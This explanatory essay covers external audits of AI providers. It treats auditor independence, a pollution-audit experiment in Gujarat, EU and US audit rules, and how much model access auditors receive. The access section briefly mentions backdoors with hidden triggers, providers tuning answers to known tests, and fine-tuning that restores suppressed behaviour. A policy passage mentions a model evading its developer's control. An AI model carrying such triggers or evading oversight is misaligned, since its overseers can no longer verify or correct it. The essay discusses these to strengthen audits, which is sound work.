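# External audits of AI providers: examining code, training data and models, and publishing the results

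## What an audit of an AI provider is

In an external audit of an AI provider, someone outside the company examines its models and how it builds and runs them, judges them against stated criteria, and reports the result. A provider is a company that builds an AI model or system and offers it to others. Auditors also call the provider the auditee.

There is demand for audits because the people who build an AI system know more about it than the businesses that buy it, the buyers know more than the people whose lives it affects, and regulators often know less than the companies they supervise. In the discussion paper *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) present audit as one remedy, alongside compulsory disclosure and official approval before sale. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt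 that disclosure alone is enough for the most capable systems, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### What a provider makes

A provider builds a chat model from a very large body of text and, later, smaller sets of model answers and human ratings. Its engineers write training code that runs this data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers so that its outputs better fit the data and ratings. The final numbers are called the weights. Together with the code that runs the model, they determine its behaviour, but they aren't written by hand, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them.

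Customers rarely use a model on its own. The provider builds a system around it, with standing instructions that precede every user's message, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and tools such as a search engine or a database. The same weights behave differently under different instructions, so a finding about the model may not hold for the product. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They propose that auditors also examine computing hardware and the company's decision-making, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer, for instance if someone steals it.

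The running example is an invented company that sells a chat model. One of its clients, a hotel chain, uses the model to screen job applicants. The chain's staff feed in a job description and a CV, the model returns a score with a short explanation, and a recruiter interviews the people with the highest scores. Suppose women score lower than equally qualified men. The fault may lie in the training data, a bug in the training code, a filter that strips out career breaks, or the hotel chain's own instructions, or with a recruiter who never looks past the first ten names. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk.

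### The four parts of an audit

An audit needs an independent examiner, stated criteria, evidence and a reported conclusion. Published definitions share most of these elements. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a software-engineering standard that describes an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, plans and the like. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, done for the purpose of accountability.

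Researchers disagree about how independent the examiner must be. Birhane and colleagues require only that the auditors work separately from the team that built the system, even if both are in the same company. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders free from commercial and political influence, which is hard to reconcile with the usual arrangement in which the audited company pays the auditor.

Criteria range from loose principles to exact thresholds, such as the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. If the screening model puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the model fails. A provider can also supply a criterion itself. If it advertises that its model's scores do not depend on an applicant's sex, an auditor can check that claim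 even without an industry standard. The DRCF therefore seems to have slightly overstated the problem when it warned in 2022 that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give only advice, not assurance (the confidence that other people may place in the conclusion).

The evidence in an audit has to concern a specific system. Birhane and colleagues exclude studies of hypothetical models that researchers trained for the study, but they accept a stand-in when the real product is out of reach. They cite an audit of Proctorio, a commercial product, in which the auditors tested the open-source software it runs on. Such a test provides weaker evidence because it misses anything the company changed afterwards.

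The auditor then writes a report, which may be for the auditee, a regulator or the public. In it, the auditor has to judge whether the results are good enough, because otherwise each reader must work that out alone.

### Evaluations, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

Several related practices lack one or more of the four parts. An evaluation tests what a model does or can do, and it can report a score without judging it against a standard. A 2021 New York City law shows how small the difference between an evaluation and an audit can be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) summarises the law as requiring a yearly "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, in which an independent auditor tests for unequal effects on protected groups, and a public summary of the results. An auditor who publishes only the selection rates has done an evaluation, which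 becomes an audit if the auditor also compares those rates with the four-fifths rule and states the outcome.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A red team might spend a week trying to get the screening model to rank applicants by religion, then report the tricks that worked. If none worked, the provider would learn something about those tricks but little about any the team hadn't tried. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outside hackers for each flaw they find, are closer to auditing, and Raji and colleagues see them as similar in spirit to audits. The hackers are outsiders who provide evidence, and the company usually publishes rules on what counts as a flaw. But no hacker has to cover the whole system or give a verdict on it.

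In an impact assessment, an organisation describes, normally in advance, what harm its plans might do and how it will limit that harm. Canadian federal bodies, for example, answer 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before they put an automated decision system into production. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires a similar exercise before high-risk processing of personal data. Cen and Alur count this exercise as an internal audit, but it does not meet the four-part definition because the company is judging its own plans. It becomes useful evidence once an outsider checks whether the company did the assessment honestly and acted on it.

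A certificate is a statement that a product meets a standard. It is often, but not always, based on an audit. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, after which the provider signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Sometimes the assessment is an audit by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU member state. In other cases, the Act lets the provider assess itself. A buyer who sees only the mark cannot tell whether the assessment was independent.

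### "Internal", "external" and "third-party"

Writers on AI audits use "internal" and "external" in incompatible ways, and they disagree most about a firm that the provider hires. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor external only if it has no contractual relationship with the target, so they count a hired firm as internal. Cen and Alur call the hired firm external, keep "internal" for people within the organisation, and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the organisation did not hire.

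The same auditors can therefore be classed as either internal or external. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo a yearly independent audit. Birhane and colleagues use these auditors as their example of internal auditors, while Cen and Alur list them as external. Verma and colleagues have only two categories, the organisation's own audit team and everyone else. For Brundage and colleagues, a third party can work under contract for the company it examines.

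It is sensible to distinguish auditors by whether they have a contract with the auditee, because a contract gives them access and usually means the auditee pays them. Auditors without one choose their own targets, struggle to get information, and risk retaliation when they publish. Still, a reader who applies a claim about auditors where the terms have a different meaning will get the facts wrong. Raji and colleagues wrote that external auditors "can only access model outputs", which fits an uninvited researcher but not a firm whose contract lets it read the training code.

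From here on, an external auditor is any auditor from outside the provider, regardless of who hires or pays them, and an internal auditor is one of the provider's own employees. Verma and colleagues use the terms this way. "Third-party" means the same as "external". Where the arrangement matters, we specify whether the provider hired the auditor, a regulator appointed them, or they acted without being invited.

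### Governance, empirical and technical audits

The DRCF also distinguishes three types of audit by what the auditor looks at. In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the organisation has the right policies and has followed them. For the screening model, the auditor would read the provider's rules on testing before release, find out who signed off, and check what happened to complaints.

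An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. The auditor might submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare the scores. This can work with black-box access, which is permission only to send inputs and see outputs, and sometimes with no permission. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority created digital avatars to learn whether gambling advertisements were reaching children online. The news organisation ProPublica compared what defendants did over two years with the predictions of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and reported racial bias. The DRCF points out that an empirical audit generally reveals a problem but not its cause.

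Finding the cause requires a technical audit, which examines the data, the source code and the training method. The auditor of the screening model would check how the training data represent women and what the training code rewarded, and would interview the developers. A technical audit takes the most time and needs the most cooperation from the provider.

The types work best together. Britain's competition authority used all three in dealing with Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of changes to how the Chrome browser supports advertising. It relied on a trustee to check Google's internal processes, experiments in which other companies tried the new technology, and functional tests of the technology itself. In the hiring case, paired CVs would establish that women score lower, the training data might explain why, and only the company's records could show whether anyone knew before release.

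Some audits fit none of the three types. Birhane and colleagues sorted 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and put "ecosystem" audits, which study the people and institutions around a system, in their own category. In one such audit, researchers ran workshops with front-line child-welfare workers and with families whose cases an algorithm had affected.

### From auditing around the computer to auditing it

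Accountants had to choose between checking a computer's outputs and examining its program long before AI auditors did. When companies began to automate their books in the 1950s, auditors kept to their manual procedures, which the profession called auditing "around the computer". *Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968), a guide to electronic data processing from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describes these procedures. The auditor took the printouts, traced a sample of transactions from the original documents to the final reports and back, recalculated some of them, and reviewed the computer's lists of rejected entries. The auditor treated the program as a "black box" and inferred what it did from known inputs and outputs.

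Davis thought this satisfactory and cheap for simple systems with plenty of printouts. But it misses any program error that doesn't appear in the sample, and it does not reveal missing controls. If the list of rejected entries includes an impossible number of working hours, the program evidently checks for that, but if there are none on the list, the check may not exist or nobody may have made the mistake. Davis avoided the phrase "around the computer" because it suggested that an auditor could ignore the computer. The guide also covers alternatives, such as running the auditor's own test transactions through the client's program or writing programs to search the client's files.

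An auditor who can only send queries to a chat model is in much the same position as the accountant with the printouts. The auditor is worse off in one respect, because no calculation gives the correct score for a CV, whereas anyone with the pay rates can recompute a payslip.

Raji and colleagues say the shift towards auditing the systems directly happened in the 1970s because of the Equity Funding scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which together pushed American companies to build controls into their accounting systems. Equity Funding sold life insurance and mutual funds from Los Angeles until it went bankrupt in April 1973. About $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books at the end of 1972 did not exist.

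The Equity Funding case is weaker evidence for auditing the computer than the press's label, "computer fraud", suggests. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), staff made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce supporting detail, so "computer-assisted fraud" would be more accurate. The committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. A professional body has an interest in finding its own standards adequate, but evidence from the auditor who came in after the collapse supports this conclusion. *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976) reports that the books showed about $108 million of loans to customers, while the detailed computer file added up to $43 million, which was the correct figure. Comparing two such totals is ordinary audit work.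 A former employee eventually exposed the fraud by talking to a securities analyst.

The computer mattered more in the clean-up. Grosman and his colleagues took control of all the computer files, copied them, and used an audit program to write to every policyholder on record. They could not rely on the files to identify the real policies, so they had to ask people outside the company. Many holders of genuine policies never replied.

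Practice changed slowly. The AICPA issued a standard, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), yet three years later the newsletter EDP Analyzer (1977) complained that companies' internal auditors still tended to "audit around" the computer. The AICPA's *Proposed statement on auditing standards* (1983) sought to clarify that an auditor's minimum duty to study a company's controls is the same for computerised accounts as for manual ones. In 2001, when a further standard on information technology appeared, the Journal of Accountancy wrote that the use of IT affected the audit of almost every organisation.

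## Whom the auditor acts for

An audit is for the people who rely on its conclusion, but the company being audited usually chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither the hotel chain that uses the screening model nor the women the model marks down have a say in who audits the provider. This arrangement matters more once a law requires the audit, because the regulator then leaves part of its work to the auditor.

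### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to audit the developers of "frontier" (most capable) AI systems. They argue that outsiders cannot see the most serious risks, and that companies cannot publish everything because some of it is legitimately secret. In their view, governments lack the staff and speed to examine the secret material on their own, but independent experts can examine it and publish their conclusions.

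Outsiders have found many faults in AI products without anyone's permission, so the premise that they cannot see the risk needs some qualification. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists studies of tenant screening, hiring, online advertising and criminal justice that led to lawsuits and redesigned products. It also describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American federal agency, tested face-recognition products for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, had published its own audit. The agency then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Brundage and colleagues can reply that all these faults showed up in the outputs of products that outsiders could use. An outsider cannot observe poor protection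 of a model's weights, or a dangerous model that only the developer's own staff use. Companies' public reports usually don't give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether someone softened the bad results.

Few people dispute that some secrets are legitimate. Publishing a full account of a provider's security weaknesses would help thieves, and publishing its training methods would help competitors. But companies may also call embarrassing facts confidential. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, says she expects politics and commerce to decide what companies redact. This is a reason to have auditors, who can read the unredacted material and judge whether the secrecy is justified. Under contract, companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, would-be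 buyers and hired hackers. But the auditor must be free to tell readers when a company is hiding too much, and auditors and companies often disagree about publication rights.

The claim about governments is the weakest of the four, at least for frontier developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that there are only about five such developers. An industry of private assessors would have to start from scratch, so government assessment might be faster as well as more independent. Experts are scarce, whoever employs them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.

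A better reason to doubt government evaluators is political. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). An agency under such a president could have excellent evaluators and still not act on their findings.

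Critics doubt that private experts are independent. AI companies are asking for outside auditors, and some of the analysts and former government evaluators in an ABC News story think the companies are trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Supporters reply that the right rules can make auditors independent. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the organisation Fathom, hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" answerable for real-world outcomes. Whether competition helps depends on who chooses the auditors, because if providers do, auditors win business by being known as lenient.

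### Appointment, payment and inspection

An auditor's independence depends mainly on who appoints them, who pays them, and who checks their work. *Outsider Oversight* describes a wide range of arrangements in other industries. For example, public agencies inspect American nursing homes, while private firms test children's toys. The audited company is more likely to pay when the auditor is private.

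Laws commonly forbid a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor can still hope for next year's contract. An auditor who reports that the screening model puts forward women at 0.7 times the rate of men may collect the full fee and never be hired by that provider again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence of this kind of pressure in credit ratings. Two agencies rated the same companies, but one was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

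The United States relies heavily on inspecting its financial auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

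Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly audit firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her co-authors tested a different way of appointing, paying and checking auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

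Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, though the system had respectable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. At most plants, that was less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples properly, so some auditors were presumably making up the readings.

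The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the firm it got.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
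- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

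To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged the two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average, and a score of one meant that they were on average one standard deviation too high.

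Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and suspiciously many were just under it. The gap was larger for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. The news article *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 per cent of plants broke the particulate limit, while ordinary audits caught only 7 per cent.

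Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not, a fall of 23 percentage points. About six months after the last audits, the plants' pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison group, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. Those plants risked the most from accurate readings, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

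Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more truthfully when the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the result.

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show which had the largest effect. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee without backchecks leaves room for bribes, and backchecks help less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find clients. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements. In 2015 the Gujarat regulator reformed its audit system based on the experiment and required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

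### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in AI, and accreditation may not solve it. In Gujarat, the auditors who filed false readings were certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licences. These safeguards were not enough while the plant chose the auditor and hardly anyone repeated the measurements.

Backchecks are harder to copy. A second team can rerun the paired-CV test on the same version of the screening model and see whether it gets the same gap between men and women. It would have more trouble checking whether the first auditor was right to call a company's safety policy adequate, since two honest experts may disagree. An accuracy bonus would therefore suit the measurable parts of an AI audit, but might tempt auditors to neglect the rest. The second team would also need the same access as the first, and the provider would have to keep the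 audited version available.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified firms. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year. If only a few firms can examine a frontier model, and some already advise its developer, few remain to choose from at random. This problem should be smaller for hiring tools, which need less specialised testing.

The plants also had a reason to respond, since the regulator's actions ranged from warning letters to orders to cut off a plant's electricity. The researchers matched 8,627 inspections with 4,269 such actions. Truthful audits of AI providers may have less effect if no authority acts on them. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

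### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU already requires audits of technology companies under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. The auditors examine how large platforms manage the risks of their recommendation algorithms, though the article does not cover AI models as such.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The EU's AI Act provides for its own access powers. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform publishes the audit report without confidential material, along with a second report on what it has done about the recommendations.

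*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned before the first reports appeared that traditional audit firms would bring their standardised methods and crowd out more ambitious ones. Three of those firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, later did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

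The overall results look strict. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2024 every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

The auditors were much gentler on the duties that matter most for a comparison with AI. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to identify and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. In the first round, only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on these duties. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. They rarely judged whether the countermeasures were adequate. For example,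 KPMG recommended that the shopping platform AliExpress adopt a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

Auditors had some excuse, because neither the law nor the profession had set benchmarks for these duties. Even so, the platforms largely ended up setting the standard by which auditors judged them.

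Some auditors gave no opinion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, where there was most reason for suspicion. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include the big audit firms, advised them to do this in many cases. The official reason was that the Commission might have evidence the auditor lacked, but Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received such disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35.

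FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored this advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X also said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the written assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO followed the industry guidance and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

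This does not prove that X dismissed FTI for its criticism. The Act lets platforms change auditors, AliExpress also changed its auditor, and other EU audit rules require rotation. But the sequence is what one would expect when the audited company chooses its auditor, and the rules did not prevent it. Albert concludes that the audits so far add very little on systemic risk, though they give outsiders some view of how platforms comply. Researchers who studied the first round had trouble working out what evidence the auditors had used.

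### The United States at the end of 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after the state's lower house had passed it 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

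The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the result. It must be given access to the material the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted documents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) sets out these rules and the fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But the developer picks the auditor. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains, the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Because developers write their own frameworks, Illinois may have the same problem as the EU, where the audited company largely sets the standard. Bias in our invented company's screening model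 would probably be outside the audit, because it isn't a catastrophic risk.

Two California laws signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems, but neither requires providers to be audited. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems under requirements on expertise, methods and independence. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the work, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 sets up a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has only ordered a study of how the state might license auditors.

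Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override the states. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports. By early December Trahan had revised the bill. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the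 new version would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft from the AI company Anthropic that would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk, such as a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The auditor would then have a duty to the government that overrides the client's wishes, but only in such extreme cases. A coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), asking for compulsory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the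 government instead of the companies.

### An "auditor of auditors" or a clearinghouse

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could punish poor work by withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. They also want an accreditation scheme with several tiers and special endorsements, so that a firm qualified to test a model for bias would not automatically be qualified to examine its security.

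An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for auditors and procedures for suspending or ending their registration, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law as signed relies instead on working groups under an existing agency.

An oversight body of this kind deals with inspection but does not change who appoints and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists proposes changing all three through a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and pay them from industry fees. Providers would still fund the audits, but no auditor would depend on a particular provider for its next job. Of the American proposals described here, this is the closest to the Gujarat rules.

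The fee scheme's one serious weakness is that companies would choose whether to join. The plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were assigned. A provider with something to hide would have good reason to stay out and hire its own auditor, unless customers or insurers refused to deal with providers that did so. The clearinghouse would also need to repeat some of its auditors' tests to know which auditors to trust.

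### Government evaluators inside the company

A government could also send its own staff. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some companies' models. There are plans to make its assessments a condition of release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement could be enforced only as far as the agency had the staff to keep up.

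Government evaluators do not depend on AI companies for business, and a company cannot replace them with a more lenient firm, as X was able to do. Their permanent presence would also help with models that change within weeks of an audit. But they answer to politicians, who may care more about economic growth or a race with China than about an unwelcome finding. A private auditor with a secure contract and a right to publish might speak more freely.

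Auditors who work inside a company may lose their independence, whoever pays them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators a permanent place in their offices, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk and go to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Civil servants working in those offices would face the same risk, though their agency could move them to another company every year or two.

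Government evaluators look practical for a handful of frontier developers, and they avoid the conflict of interest that fees create for private auditors. They are less practical for the many more companies that sell tools for hiring, lending or medicine, because no agency could station staff in all of them. Private auditors are more realistic for those companies, preferably with a public body assigning the auditors and repeating some of their tests.

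## The kinds of access an auditor can be given

Even a well-paid, independent auditor will find little without enough access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the software-testing terms black-box, grey-box and white-box to describe how much of a model an auditor can see. It adds outside-the-box access for information beyond the model itself, such as code, data and documents.

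### Black-box access

Black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs, is enough for the paired-CV test. The auditor could also add career breaks to some of the CVs and measure how the scores change. But the auditor sees only the combined result of the weights, the filters and the standing instructions, and cannot test each one separately to find the cause of a score. The model's written explanation doesn't reliably show the cause either, because it is just another output. If a model marks a woman down for a career break, its explanation may cite a lack of leadership experience instead. The auditor also learns nothing about kinds of CV that they didn't think to send.

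### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some internal information, and providers can give a little or a lot. They might share output probabilities, which show how likely a language model considered each possible next piece of text before it picked one. Suppose the screening model scores a man's CV and a woman's CV 7 out of 10 each. The probabilities might show that the man was almost certain to get a 7, while the woman was nearly as likely to get a 6. With black-box access, the auditor would have to run both CVs many times to notice this.

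Probabilities describe the output in more detail, but they do not show what inside the model produced it. To see that, the auditor needs activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer. A provider that shares only some activations controls which parts of this computation the auditor can examine.

### White-box access

White-box access means full access to the weights and activations, with permission to modify the model. The auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The auditor can use gradients to search for the words in a CV that lower its score, rather than guessing. They can also look for activations that correlate with an applicant's sex when the CV has no name on it, alter those activations, and see whether the score changes.

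An auditor who is allowed to modify the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. A provider may have trained its model not to rank people by religion, but the model may still be able to do it. If the auditor restores the behaviour with brief fine-tuning, a client could too.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. They say this still allows every white-box testing technique, so the auditor loses very little.

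But weights contain no record of how they were trained. An auditor with access only to the weights could not tell which documents led the screening model to penalize career breaks, or whether anyone at the company knew that it did.

### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, documents, logs, internal test results and staff. The auditor of the screening model could read the code of the filter that strips out career breaks, count how often the training data describe women in senior jobs, and check whether an internal test found the gap before release.

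Access to documents does not replace the other kinds of access. An auditor who had read every company document would still have to run the model to learn how it scores a particular CV. The documents provided can range from a model card, which is a short summary of a model, to the complete records of its training.

A review by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how narrow such access can be. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to find out whether a malicious user could make it dangerous. METR reviewed the methods and results of those experiments and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope, and a non-disclosure agreement gave the company the right to approve METR's public account.

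### Time, computing power and other conditions

Two auditors with the same kind of access can get very different amounts of work done. Suppose the auditor of the screening model wants to test 20 occupations with 1,000 pairs of CVs each. That takes 40,000 queries, or 40 days if the provider allows 1,000 a day. In two weeks, the auditor could cover only seven occupations.

White-box work also takes computing power, which the provider has to supply if the weights must stay on its machines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the European Commission's own evaluations of AI models, lets the Commission specify how fast the model must respond and how many queries it must handle. It also forbids the provider from imposing constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

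Auditors often need a version of the model without its safeguards. If a filter blocks every answer that mentions religion, tests of the finished product may show no religious bias, even though the underlying model still scores applicants lower for their faith. Auditors also need the finished product, because that is what applicants encounter.

Interviews can give auditors information that the company never wrote down. An engineer can explain what a column in a dataset means, or why the team abandoned a test halfway through. Engineers will probably speak less freely if a manager is in the room.

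### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A chat model accepts so many inputs that auditors can try only a tiny share and must guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. A provider that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased.

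These are good reasons to distrust a favourable conclusion, but much weaker reasons to distrust an unfavourable one. If paired CVs show that women score lower, the auditor has found a fault, whatever the weights might show. A test that finds no gap may have missed a fault that other CVs would reveal. The paper's conclusions are also milder than its title. It recommends that auditors disclose what access they had, and that they be given more where more scrutiny is wanted.

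While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some force for chat models, because their behaviour depends so heavily on their weights, but that is a reason to show auditors the weights and training data as well as the outputs.

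### Protecting the provider's secrets

Providers have three serious objections to deeper access. It could make the model's weights easier to steal, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. An auditor who learns a company's training methods may later work for a competitor. Training data and customer logs can contain personal information, such as CVs, that people never agreed to let an auditor read.

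None of these objections justifies refusing all access. Theft is a risk mainly when the auditor can take a copy, which de facto white-box access prevents. The other two objections concern what people read and remember, so they call for rules about who sees what, and where.

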